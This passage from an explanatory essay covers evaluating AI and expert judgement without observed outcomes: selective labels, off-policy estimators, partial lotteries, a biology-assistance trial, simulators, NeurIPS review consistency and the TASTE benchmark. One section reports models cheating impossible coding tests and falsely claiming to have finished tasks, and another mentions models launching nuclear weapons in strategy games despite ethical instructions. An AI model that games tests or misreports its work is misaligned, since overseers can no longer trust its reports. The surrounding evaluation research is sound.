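The committee's success rate is 9 in 20, or 45%. The model's could be anywhere from 5 in 20 (25%), if all 12 of its other choices would have failed, to 17 in 20 (85%), if all would have succeeded. The model beats the committee if more than 4 of those 12 proposals would have succeeded, but the files don't show how many would have. D'Amour calls such cases an ambiguous set. A bigger archive does not narrow the range. With 1,000 proposals in the same proportions, 120 outcomes are missing and the range is still 60 percentage points wide. It would narrow to 10 points if the model agreed with the committee on 18 of its 20 choices. Old decisions are therefore most informative about models that rarely disagree with the people they might advise, which are also the models with the least to add.

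We can't assume that the 12 unfunded proposals would have done as well as the 8 that both chose, because the committee may have turned them down for reasons that never reached the file, such as a poor interview. If those reasons were sound, the 12 would have done worse than the 8, but if they were prejudice, the 12 might have done just as well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values when a judge sees more than the algorithm does. To get a single number, it has to assume that among cases with the same file, the recorded outcomes are typical of the unrecorded ones, and that every kind of case had some chance of release.

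*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how some researchers fill in missing outcomes by assuming a bad result wherever several decision-makers consistently said no. This may be fair for loans to applicants who are plainly insolvent. For research ideas, it assumes that the consensus is right, so a model would lose marks for each good idea it found that others had wrongly rejected.

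### Reweighting old decisions

Companies that recommend films or songs meet the same problem whenever they want to try out a new recommendation system on old data. Their usual answer is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from decisions made under an old one. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. If the old policy rarely took an action that the new one would take often, the evaluator counts each recorded instance of it more heavily. Write x for the situation, a for the action taken and r for the reward that followed, and let π₀ and π be the old and new policies. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the new policy's value over n recorded decisions is

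V(π) ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all i of [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces the weighting to the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

Suppose that half of the 100 proposals improve a familiar method and half try something new. The old committee gave each familiar proposal a 30% chance of funding and each new one a 10% chance, so it funded 15 familiar projects, of which 6 succeeded, and 5 new ones, of which 3 succeeded. A model would reverse the chances. To estimate its results from the committee's, each familiar success counts as 1/3 (0.1/0.3) and each new success as 3 (0.3/0.1), which gives 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 3 = 11 successes, compared with the committee's 9. This is correct if the success rates hold, because the model would fund 5 familiar projects with a 40% success rate and 15 new ones with a 60% success rate. But the estimate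 is fragile because it depends on only five new projects, and one more failure among them would have lowered it to 8.

Now suppose the committee had never funded a new method. The record would contain only familiar projects, and the same sum would give 2. The formula would leave out the other nine successes, and the result would give no sign that they were missing. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate falls short by exactly the reward the new policy would have earned on options the old policy never took. More data of the same kind makes an evaluator more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

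The error can also make the new policy look better than it is. If the evaluator scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, an untried option still adds 0 to the sum, but 0 is now the score for a perfect record. The model's estimated total is −3 when the true total is −9. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on this scale in which one policy is worth −0.1 and another −0.7. If the worse policy makes 60% of its choices among options that nobody tried, the method may rank it higher even with unlimited data.

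A committee that ranks proposals and funds the top 20 is the extreme case, because each proposal's chance of being funded is either 1 or 0. Websites that rank search results with a fixed rule have the same problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gets around it by using the randomness in what users click, but grant committees have no user clicks to provide that randomness.

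Sachdeva and colleagues tried three ways to handle options that the old policy never took: forbidding the new policy from taking them, predicting their missing rewards, and considering only policies that stay close to the old one. They found that staying close worked particularly well for learning good policies from old data. It is less attractive for testing judgement because, like forbidding untried options, it discards the disagreements that an examiner most wants to score. Predicting the missing rewards keeps those disagreements but scores them against a guess. The doubly robust method combines predictions with weights and is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate, but its estimate for an option that nobody tried depends entirely on the prediction.

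### Putting chance into the decisions

A funder can reduce this problem by giving some of the proposals it would otherwise reject a chance of being funded. In a *partial lottery*, the committee funds the proposals it is sure are strong, rejects those it is sure are weak, and draws lots among the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have both used versions of this. Suppose the committee funds 10 proposals outright and awards 10 more grants by lot among the next 40, giving each a one-in-four chance. If 9 of the 12 proposals that only the model favoured are in that group, two or three of them will typically win a grant each year, and each winner represents four proposals in the estimate. After enough years, the examiner can estimate how such proposals do. Only the other 3 of the model's 20 choices remain entirely unknown, which cuts the range of possible scores from 60 points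 to 15, plus sampling error.

Choosing how much randomness to add involves a trade-off. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that giving every option the same probability protects best against the worst case when nobody knows which policy will need testing or which options give good results. But it can waste many observations. In a simulation with 10,000 options, 1,000 observations concentrated on the promising ones gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly, when the policy under test also favoured promising options. A lottery among the middle proposals is a sensible compromise, because the committee gives up only the choices it was least sure about. However, it provides no evidence on the proposals the committee confidently rejected, which would probably include any brilliant idea that everybody misjudged.

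Chance can also enter through who decides. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Since the defendants were otherwise alike, the judges had accidentally run an experiment, and at least 136 studies have since used differences of this kind. In the simplest version, with two decision-makers,

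effect of the decision = difference in average outcome / difference in how often they make it.

Suppose a funder sends proposals at random to a generous panel, which funds 30%, or a strict one, which funds 20%. Among all applicants, whether funded or not, 15% of those before the generous panel and 12% of those before the strict one go on to an important result. Dividing the 3-point difference in results by the 10-point difference in funding gives an estimated effect of 30 percentage points for proposals whose funding depended on the panel. This assumes that the panels affect applicants only through the grant. If the generous panel also writes better feedback, the estimate includes the effect of that feedback. It also assumes that the generous panel would fund anything the strict panel would fund, which is doubtful for research because panels often differ in taste as well as generosity. However,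 Chyn and colleagues explain that the estimate still has a causal meaning under a weaker condition that needs to hold only on average.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to test algorithms. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because that judge's record has the fewest missing outcomes, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it released no more than a stricter judge did. They could then compare how many of the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return. This method doesn't measure whether the algorithm would correctly release defendants whom the lenient judge jailed.

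### Testing the advice rather than the adviser

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compare two decision procedures without knowing how good either one is. The researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The data cover 1,891 hearings. The judge made every decision, so no defendant was jailed solely on an untested algorithm's recommendation.

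Suppose each group has 1,000 hearings. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same unknown number M of people who would offend if released. Without the recommendations, the judge jails 250 people, and 150 of those released offend. With them, the judge jails 260, and 145 of those released offend. Wrongful releases fall by 5, so the number of would-be offenders in jail rises by 5, from M − 150 to M − 145. The other 5 of the 10 extra people in jail would not have offended. The judge therefore makes the same number of errors with the recommendations as without them, and we can calculate this without knowing M.

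In the real trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions. They could not calculate an exact score for the algorithm working alone, because it never made the decisions itself, but their bounds showed that it would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges in its bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The studies used different settings and methods, so whether judges' private impressions improve on an algorithm may well depend on the court.

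The laboratory could copy the Wisconsin design by showing its funding committee the model's recommendations for a random half of the proposals. The laboratory would learn whether the advice improves the committee's choices, as long as applicants don't know which half they are in. A null result could mean that the model gave poor advice or that the committee ignored good advice.

### A trial that buys the comparison

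Some questions about AI are about a counterfactual. To learn how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a biology laboratory, a researcher needs to know what the beginner would have managed without it. Benchmarks of biological knowledge can't answer this, because they don't compare beginners with and without the chatbot. In a randomised trial, each person still has only one outcome, but because chance decides who gets the chatbot, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), the difference the chatbot makes to a person's outcome.

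*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

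Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. By the usual approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

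Other measures in the trial leaned towards a benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling was a reasonable use of scarce data, but it is weaker evidence than a measure fixed in advance, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

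Hong and colleagues also asked participants whether language models had helped them or, if they had no access, would have helped. Over the weeks, people without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while people with access became less convinced that the models had helped. A survey in place of the trial would therefore have given an answer that depended on whether the people surveyed had access to the models.

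The trial provided a real comparison, but it took up to 156 hours of each participant's time, and the results came months after the models it evaluated. Those models were from mid-2025, so the trial's estimate does not carry over to later ones.

### Decisions that come once

A trial needs many cases. Take a strategist, human or machine, who faces decisions with two options and picks the better one 60% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. To tell the two apart with the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the skill, an examiner needs

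n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent decisions. A strategist who is right 70% of the time would need about 47, and one who is right 55% of the time about 780. A chief executive who makes five major decisions a year would take almost 39 years to reach 194. A war or a merger supplies one.

One result is weak evidence about a strategist's skill. If an examiner thinks a strategist is equally likely to be skilled (right 60% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time), a single success should raise the probability of skill to 55% and a single failure should lower it to 44%. Luck also produces impressive records. If 1,000 strategists make five decisions each by coin toss, about 31 will get all five right, and they are the ones who attract attention.

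The calculation makes scoring look easier than it is, because it assumes that every decision can be marked right or wrong. A country that wins a war might still have been better off avoiding it. The calculation also requires the decisions to be independent, but ten choices made during one campaign or market boom are subject to mostly the same luck.

A model is easier to test than a general because the same version can answer many questions at once. D'Amour notes that an AI system, unlike a human decision-maker, can be run again on closed cases. An examiner could ask it about 194 past mergers in an afternoon, but would have outcomes only for what the companies actually did, and the model's training data might include how the deals turned out.

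### Replaying the decision in a simulator

A simulator seems to solve this problem because it can be restarted from the same position to try the other option. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, an interview about testing models that advise on national security, the host Jordan Schneider points out that experiments are possible in software, but nobody can run a real one on whether to invade a country or sign a treaty. One of his guests, John Chen of the University of Arizona, has language models play Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilisations compete for about 500 turns through war, science and diplomacy. Another test, Vending-Bench, gives a model a virtual shop and measures how much money it makes.

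A simulator can produce both Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without a decision, and running 194 games takes only computing time. Chen describes models that play poorly, and Schneider compares their level to that of a seven-year-old with 20 hours of practice. The models also differ in their preferences (Claude favours science), and ethical instructions did not stop some of them from launching nuclear weapons in the games. A test that only measures how a model behaves does not need a counterfactual, so it avoids part of the problem, but it does not show whether the behaviour was wise.

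To judge wisdom, a simulator has to get the consequences of decisions right, and its designers wrote those consequences into it. If Civilization V rewards early expansion, a model that expands early wins, even if the same strategy would fail for a real state. Running more games measures more precisely how well a model plays, but does not make the game more realistic. Designers can check a simulated shop against real ones, since shops are cheap and plentiful, and Vending-Bench's developers have also run a real shop. Checking a simulated war would take real wars, and nobody can observe how a real war would have gone if its leaders had decided differently, which is why the simulator was needed. Simulation therefore works better for decisions that could be tested with affordable experiments than for the rare decisions that need it most.

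A game with explicit rules may still help rule out bad advisers. A model that cannot follow the consequences of its own moves in the game is unlikely to do better where the rules are unknown. Success in the game is much weaker evidence that a model will advise well.

### When the experiment would be the disaster

Some experiments would settle a question but are too dangerous to run. A developer could find out whether an AI system would use an opportunity to cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity and watching. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is unsafe for sufficiently advanced systems, so researchers test substitutes. They ask questions designed to reveal dishonesty, study small models deliberately trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in a system's internal activity. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the case they cannot test.

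Researchers can observe misconduct where it does no damage. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These are alarming counts of real behaviour, but extending them to situations with lives at stake runs into the same difficulty as the inverse-propensity formula. Any responsible test policy gives the dangerous situations probability zero, so researchers have to predict how a system would behave in them. A staged release, which gives a system a little more freedom each time it behaves well, widens the range of situations researchers can observe, but some still have to be left out.

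Physicists could correct their belief in the aether because experiments contradicted it without causing much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on advanced AI lacks such safe feedback, since people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only when the harm occurs. Overly cautious assessments also go uncorrected, because if a developer withholds a system that looks dangerous, nobody finds out what it would have done, just as nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A developer's record therefore covers only systems that someone thought safe enough to release, and even if those systems behave well for a long time, that may be only because a dangerous opportunity has not yet come up.

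## Expert disagreement that comes from error

When examiners have no outcome or counterfactual to score against, they usually turn to experts. The experts may disagree, as the five scientists did over projects A and B. If one project would do more for the laboratory, at least two of the five are wrong.

*Noise* is scatter in verdicts on a question that has a right answer. Disagreement that comes from different values is therefore not noise. A mistake that every expert shares, such as the belief in the aether, is not noise either, because it produces no scatter.

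Even a single expert can judge the same evidence differently on different occasions. Whether two fingerprints came from the same finger is a matter of fact, and *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes an FBI study in which 72 examiners judged 25 items a second time. They repeated about 90% of their verdicts that two prints did or did not match, but only 68% of their verdicts that the evidence was inconclusive. Different values or training can't explain the changes, because the same person was judging the same prints.

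### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference, when they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that both finished reviewing. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report these decisions:

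| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

*Raw agreement*, the plain share of matching verdicts, is (99 + 580) / 882, or 77%. That sounds respectable, but committees that reject most papers will often agree by accident. Two committees that accepted these same shares of papers at random would both accept 5.2% of them and both reject 59.7%, so they would agree 64.9% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement on chance the raters achieved:

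κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34.

The 2014 figures give a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the two experiments found nearly the same level of agreement even though the conference had grown more than fivefold. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because the 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, kappa is 0.31.

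When one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with about 77% if both had chosen at random. The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved prominent talks. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts.

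Only some of this disagreement comes from error. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had plainly made an error by missing an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found.

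Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They modelled each 2014 score as the sum of a view of the paper's quality shared by all its reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after removing leniency is particular to the reviewer. They call this half subjective, but it would also include errors that other reviewers don't share, such as misreading a theorem, and the model can't separate these from taste.

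Consistent committees can still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also made a rough check on correctness by comparing scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, although scores did predict citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Some weakening is expected among accepted papers, since nearly all had scored well. Still, they conclude that the committees were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

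### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, agreement between two raters reveals how often each of them is right. Suppose they choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With only two options, two wrong raters must give the same wrong answer. The agreement rate is therefore

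q = p² + (1 − p)²,

and if the raters do better than chance,

p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2.

*TASTE*, the test in which models compare AI safety research proposals, reports agreement rates of 53% for researchers' first opinions, 68% for opinions they held strongly after discussion, and 77% for the pairs in the final test. Under the formula, these rates correspond to accuracies of about 62%, 80% and 87%. Agreement is lower than accuracy here because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

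Imperfect labels put a ceiling on scores, just as an imperfect proxy does. A flawless model scores only p, and a model that is right with probability m, independently of the rater, scores

s = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

If the labels are 87% accurate, a flawless model scores 87%, while another researcher as accurate as the researchers who wrote the labels scores 77%. A model that matched the labels on 80% of pairs would therefore be more accurate than those researchers.

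The formula depends on assumptions that real raters rarely meet:

- It assumes that the raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies are a and b, agreement fixes only the product (2a − 1)(2b − 1), which equals 2q − 1. Agreement of 77% fits a labeller who is right 95% of the time and a colleague who is right 80% of the time, and it fits the reverse. The ceiling could lie anywhere from 77% to 100%. An examiner needs at least a third rater to start telling them apart.
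- It assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose raters are always right on half the questions and toss a coin on the rest. They are right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%.
- It assumes that errors are independent. If the same misleading phrase fools both raters on 20% of the questions, agreement of 77% means that each is right only 66% of the time.

The formula has a second solution, 1 − p, so agreement of 53% fits raters who are right 38% of the time as well as raters who are right 62% of the time. Choosing the larger number means assuming that experts do better than chance. The formula works better for paired comparisons, where neither option is favoured in advance, than for accept-or-reject decisions. For the two imaginary NeurIPS committees that pick at random, it would give an accuracy of 77%.

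### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, which they published in August 2026 through a research fellowship at Anthropic, to measure judgement where first opinions barely agree. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three research proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in all. Each prompt describes a problem, such as tests that keep missing the attacks a system meets in use. The team then recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each prompt.

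Each researcher first scored every proposal alone from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Five prompts took 90 minutes of individual scoring and 60 minutes of discussion, and the whole exercise took about 90 hours of researchers' time.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that researcher had not talked to. This design matters, because two people who have just discussed a proposal may agree only because one persuaded the other. The agreement rates for proposals written for the same prompt were as follows:

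| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The reported rise in agreement from 53% to 68% therefore combines two changes, discussion and keeping only strong opinions. Keeping only strong opinions raised agreement to 59%, while discussion alone lowered it to 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only when both were used. The 68% figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by around 12 points in either direction.

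The test pairs proposals across prompts as well as within them. Keeping only pairs with strong confidence and a two-point gap left 166, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The answer key is the confident researcher's preference, and the two people that researcher had not talked to agree with it 77% of the time.

The 77% is an estimate that depends partly on which pairs are counted. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score at random from the two other researchers who had rated it, and compared the two scores. Counting only pairs that another researcher had scored in full gives 83%, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals gives about 70%. On the simple formula, a flawless model would score about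 91% if the figure is 83%, and about 82% if it is 70%.

The 19 models they tested, released between October 2025 and July 2026, scored far below all of these figures. Guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%, and Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, 45%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points, so the order of the models means little. If the key is 87% accurate, Fable 5's 60% corresponds to being right about 64% of the time, with a range of 50% to 77%.

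Part of the shortfall seems to come from models misunderstanding the task. The instructions told the researchers to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the prompt. Models received the same instructions, but when both proposals answered the same prompt, their written justifications relied mainly on fit with the prompt in 42% of cases. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts and 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the shared prompt improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. This is too few pairs to estimate how much clearer instructions would help, but a low score on TASTE doesn't only reflect poor taste.

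### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The causes fall into four kinds, plus a remainder.

| Kind of cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Mistake | Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Mistake | It was unclear how far a proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
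| Missing knowledge | One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Different predictions | They expected different results, for instance from a technique in a new setting | 23% |
| Different values | They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | | 19% |

Mistakes and missing knowledge account for 37% of the disagreements, and an extra hour of reading could probably remove many of them. Disagreements that come from different predictions are harder to classify. There is a right answer to whether a technique will work in a new setting, so two researchers who expect opposite results can't both be right, but neither has necessarily made a mistake, because the evidence available today may support both expectations. Averaging their forecasts makes sense even if neither can persuade the other, but averaging is much harder to justify when the disagreement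 comes from different values.

In one recorded discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner thought it unoriginal and preferred one with a more surprising idea. He told her he respected her view, and both kept their original rankings.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because sorting the disagreements was itself a judgement task and had only one rater. Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one of them. A researcher who says a proposal won't work may also be expressing a dislike of that kind of research, so the disagreement could be classed under either predictions or values.

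### More raters

If raters err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. Three researchers who are each right 62% of the time reach 68% by voting, five reach 72%, and eleven reach 80%. Eleven first opinions would be about as accurate as the strong opinions that Baig and colleagues obtained after discussion, without discarding any pairs. At TASTE's pace, eleven researchers per prompt would need about 150 hours.

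An examiner who only wants to know which of two models is better may do well to spend the same hours on more pairs rather than on more ratings per pair. If each label is correct with probability p, label errors multiply the measured gap between the models by 2p − 1. The test then needs roughly 1/(2q − 1) times as many pairs as it would with flawless labels, where q is the rate at which two raters agree. That is 17 times as many pairs at 53% agreement and about three times as many at 68%. At 53% agreement, a test with one rating per pair needs 17 ratings for each one needed with a flawless key. With eleven voters per pair, it needs fewer pairs but about 31 ratings. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise report from simulations that more items help more than more raters when the standard is a majority vote.

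Their advice changes when the standard is the whole spread of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, simulated two models, one that gives verdicts exactly as human raters do and another with random noise mixed in. It fitted the simulation to collections of human ratings, including social-media comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety, and varied the number of items and raters to see when a statistical test could tell the models apart. For every collection, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Researchers commonly use three to five. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give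 more repeatable results than fewer.

The measures that benefit from having many raters distinguish a comment that 60% of people call toxic from one that 95% call toxic. This makes sense for offensiveness, because the spread of opinion is part of what the examiner wants to know. When a question has one right answer, the spread mostly shows how hard the raters found it. The simulations address reliability, not validity, in both cases.

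Extra ratings also add less information than they seem to when the same few people supply them, because a harsh rater tends to be harsh on every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking raters across items. On the toxicity data, where each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments, this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. TASTE is more exposed to this problem than most tests, since three researchers supplied 79 of its 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38.

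The NeurIPS results show that real panels can agree with each other much less than panels of independent reviewers would. Under Cortes and Lawrence's model, the scores of two single reviewers should correlate at about 0.50, and the average scores of two panels of three independent reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The committees' average scores actually correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Reviewers on the same committee probably influenced one another, so some of their agreement was peculiar to that committee.

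### Structured discussion

Discussion can correct mistakes that a vote would only outvote, but it also lets a confident person lead the others astray. Structured methods try to reduce that risk while still letting experts correct their mistakes. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually without knowing who said what. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their differences and answer again in private, and an organiser then averages the answers. TASTE uses a similar procedure to IDEA, but takes one researcher's revised verdict instead of an average.

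Baig and colleagues checked whether discussion did more than combine the partners' existing opinions. When they averaged the scores that partners had given before talking, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% for strong individual opinions. After discussion, it was 68%. So the partners seem to have learned something from each other that their scores did not contain, which fits the finding that many disagreements began with a misread proposal or an unknown paper. However, the comparison involves only 44 to 70 cases in each condition, and different pairs count as strongly held before and after discussion. By contrast, a 2012 study of medical grant applications by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues, cited by Beygelzimer and colleagues, concluded that panel discussion did not make reviews more reliable.

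Showing raters an earlier verdict can also make them less careful. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, an article in the translation trade press, reports an experiment in which raters revised existing lists of translation errors instead of starting from scratch. Their ratings improved on the whole. But when the researchers planted false errors in the lists, a minority of raters left about 80% of the false errors in place. Judged only by their agreement with the earlier lists, these raters would have seemed reliable.

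Experts can agree because they share habits, even when nobody is careless. The expert annotators for *AI2D-RST* (2019), a collection of 1,000 labelled school science diagrams, developed the labelling rules together by discussing examples. The paper acknowledges that their agreement is probably somewhat circular. TASTE compares researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, but all ten came from two neighbouring institutions and followed the same instructions, which included an example of an excellent proposal. Researchers trained elsewhere might agree with the key less often.

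Lack of time limits what any of these methods can do. The researchers had 18 minutes alone with each set of three proposals and 12 minutes to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Baig and colleagues' work doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Misreadings caused 17% of the disagreements, which suggests the doubt was justified.

### Do the filters keep only the easy pairs?

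Filtering by confidence assumes that experts can often tell when they are guessing. It also discards the close pairs, so the test may measure only whether a model can detect obvious differences.

The numbers support part of this. After discussion, the researchers' scores implied more than 8,500 comparisons between proposals from different prompts with a gap of at least one point. Only 135 of these had both strong confidence and a gap of two points. Raising the minimum gap from one point to two lifted agreement from 64% to 79% without changing anyone's verdict. Filters like this can raise agreement without making any rater more accurate. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half. They agree on 66% of all pairs, but discarding the harder half would raise that to 82%.

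However, Baig and colleagues kept or dropped each pair based on one researcher's confidence and scores, and used the other researchers' opinions only as a check. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of those opinions went against the key. Fable 5 matched the key on 56% of these disputed pairs and on 64% of the 63 pairs where the other researchers mostly agreed with the key, a difference too small to mean much with so few disputed pairs.

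The pairs were not easy for models either. If the filters had left only pairs of one sound proposal and one absurd one, leading models would surely have scored well above 60%. If a model can't match researchers on the clearest pairs, there is no reason to trust it on closer ones. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model could learn to spot weak proposals without being able to rank good ones. The NeurIPS committees seem to have had the same limitation.

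Close calls also explain only part of the disagreement. NeurIPS chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these near misses as disagreements, the rate fell from 23% to 16%. The other committee was least likely to repeat a committee's most enthusiastic verdict, the choice of a paper for a prominent talk. A strong opinion is therefore not reliable evidence that others would share it, and Baig and colleagues were right to check.

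Confidence also varies from person to person. Four of the ten researchers supplied no labels, while the one who supplied 38 agreed with the other pair 62% of the time when strongly confident after discussion, hardly more than the 59% for their solo opinions. To some extent, the filter selects researchers who are willing to say they are sure. An examiner could find out how much by asking new researchers to judge a sample of both the kept and the discarded pairs, alone and without seeing the key. If the new researchers agreed with one another much more on the kept pairs, those pairs would be easier, but if they agreed equally on both, the original confidence ratings would mostly reflect the people who gave them.

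## Expert disagreement about what counts as good

Two scientists can read the same proposals carefully, know the same literature and expect the same results, yet rank the proposals differently because they want different things from research. Neither has made a mistake, so an examiner can't produce an answer key by correcting one of them.

### Unlimited time and information

To separate differences in standards from noise, suppose the five scientists who split three to two over projects A and B could read every cited paper, repeat the pilot experiments and even see how each project would turn out. Anyone who had misread a proposal would notice, and the scientists' predictions would agree because they had all seen the results. But if A opened a small new field and B made a widely used method 10% faster, some might still prefer A and others B.

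The disagreements that Baig and colleagues traced to different values, 21% of the total, are the most likely to persist, though evidence might resolve some of them. A scientist who says she values novelty may really be predicting that novel work succeeds, and she might change her mind if she saw that it had not.

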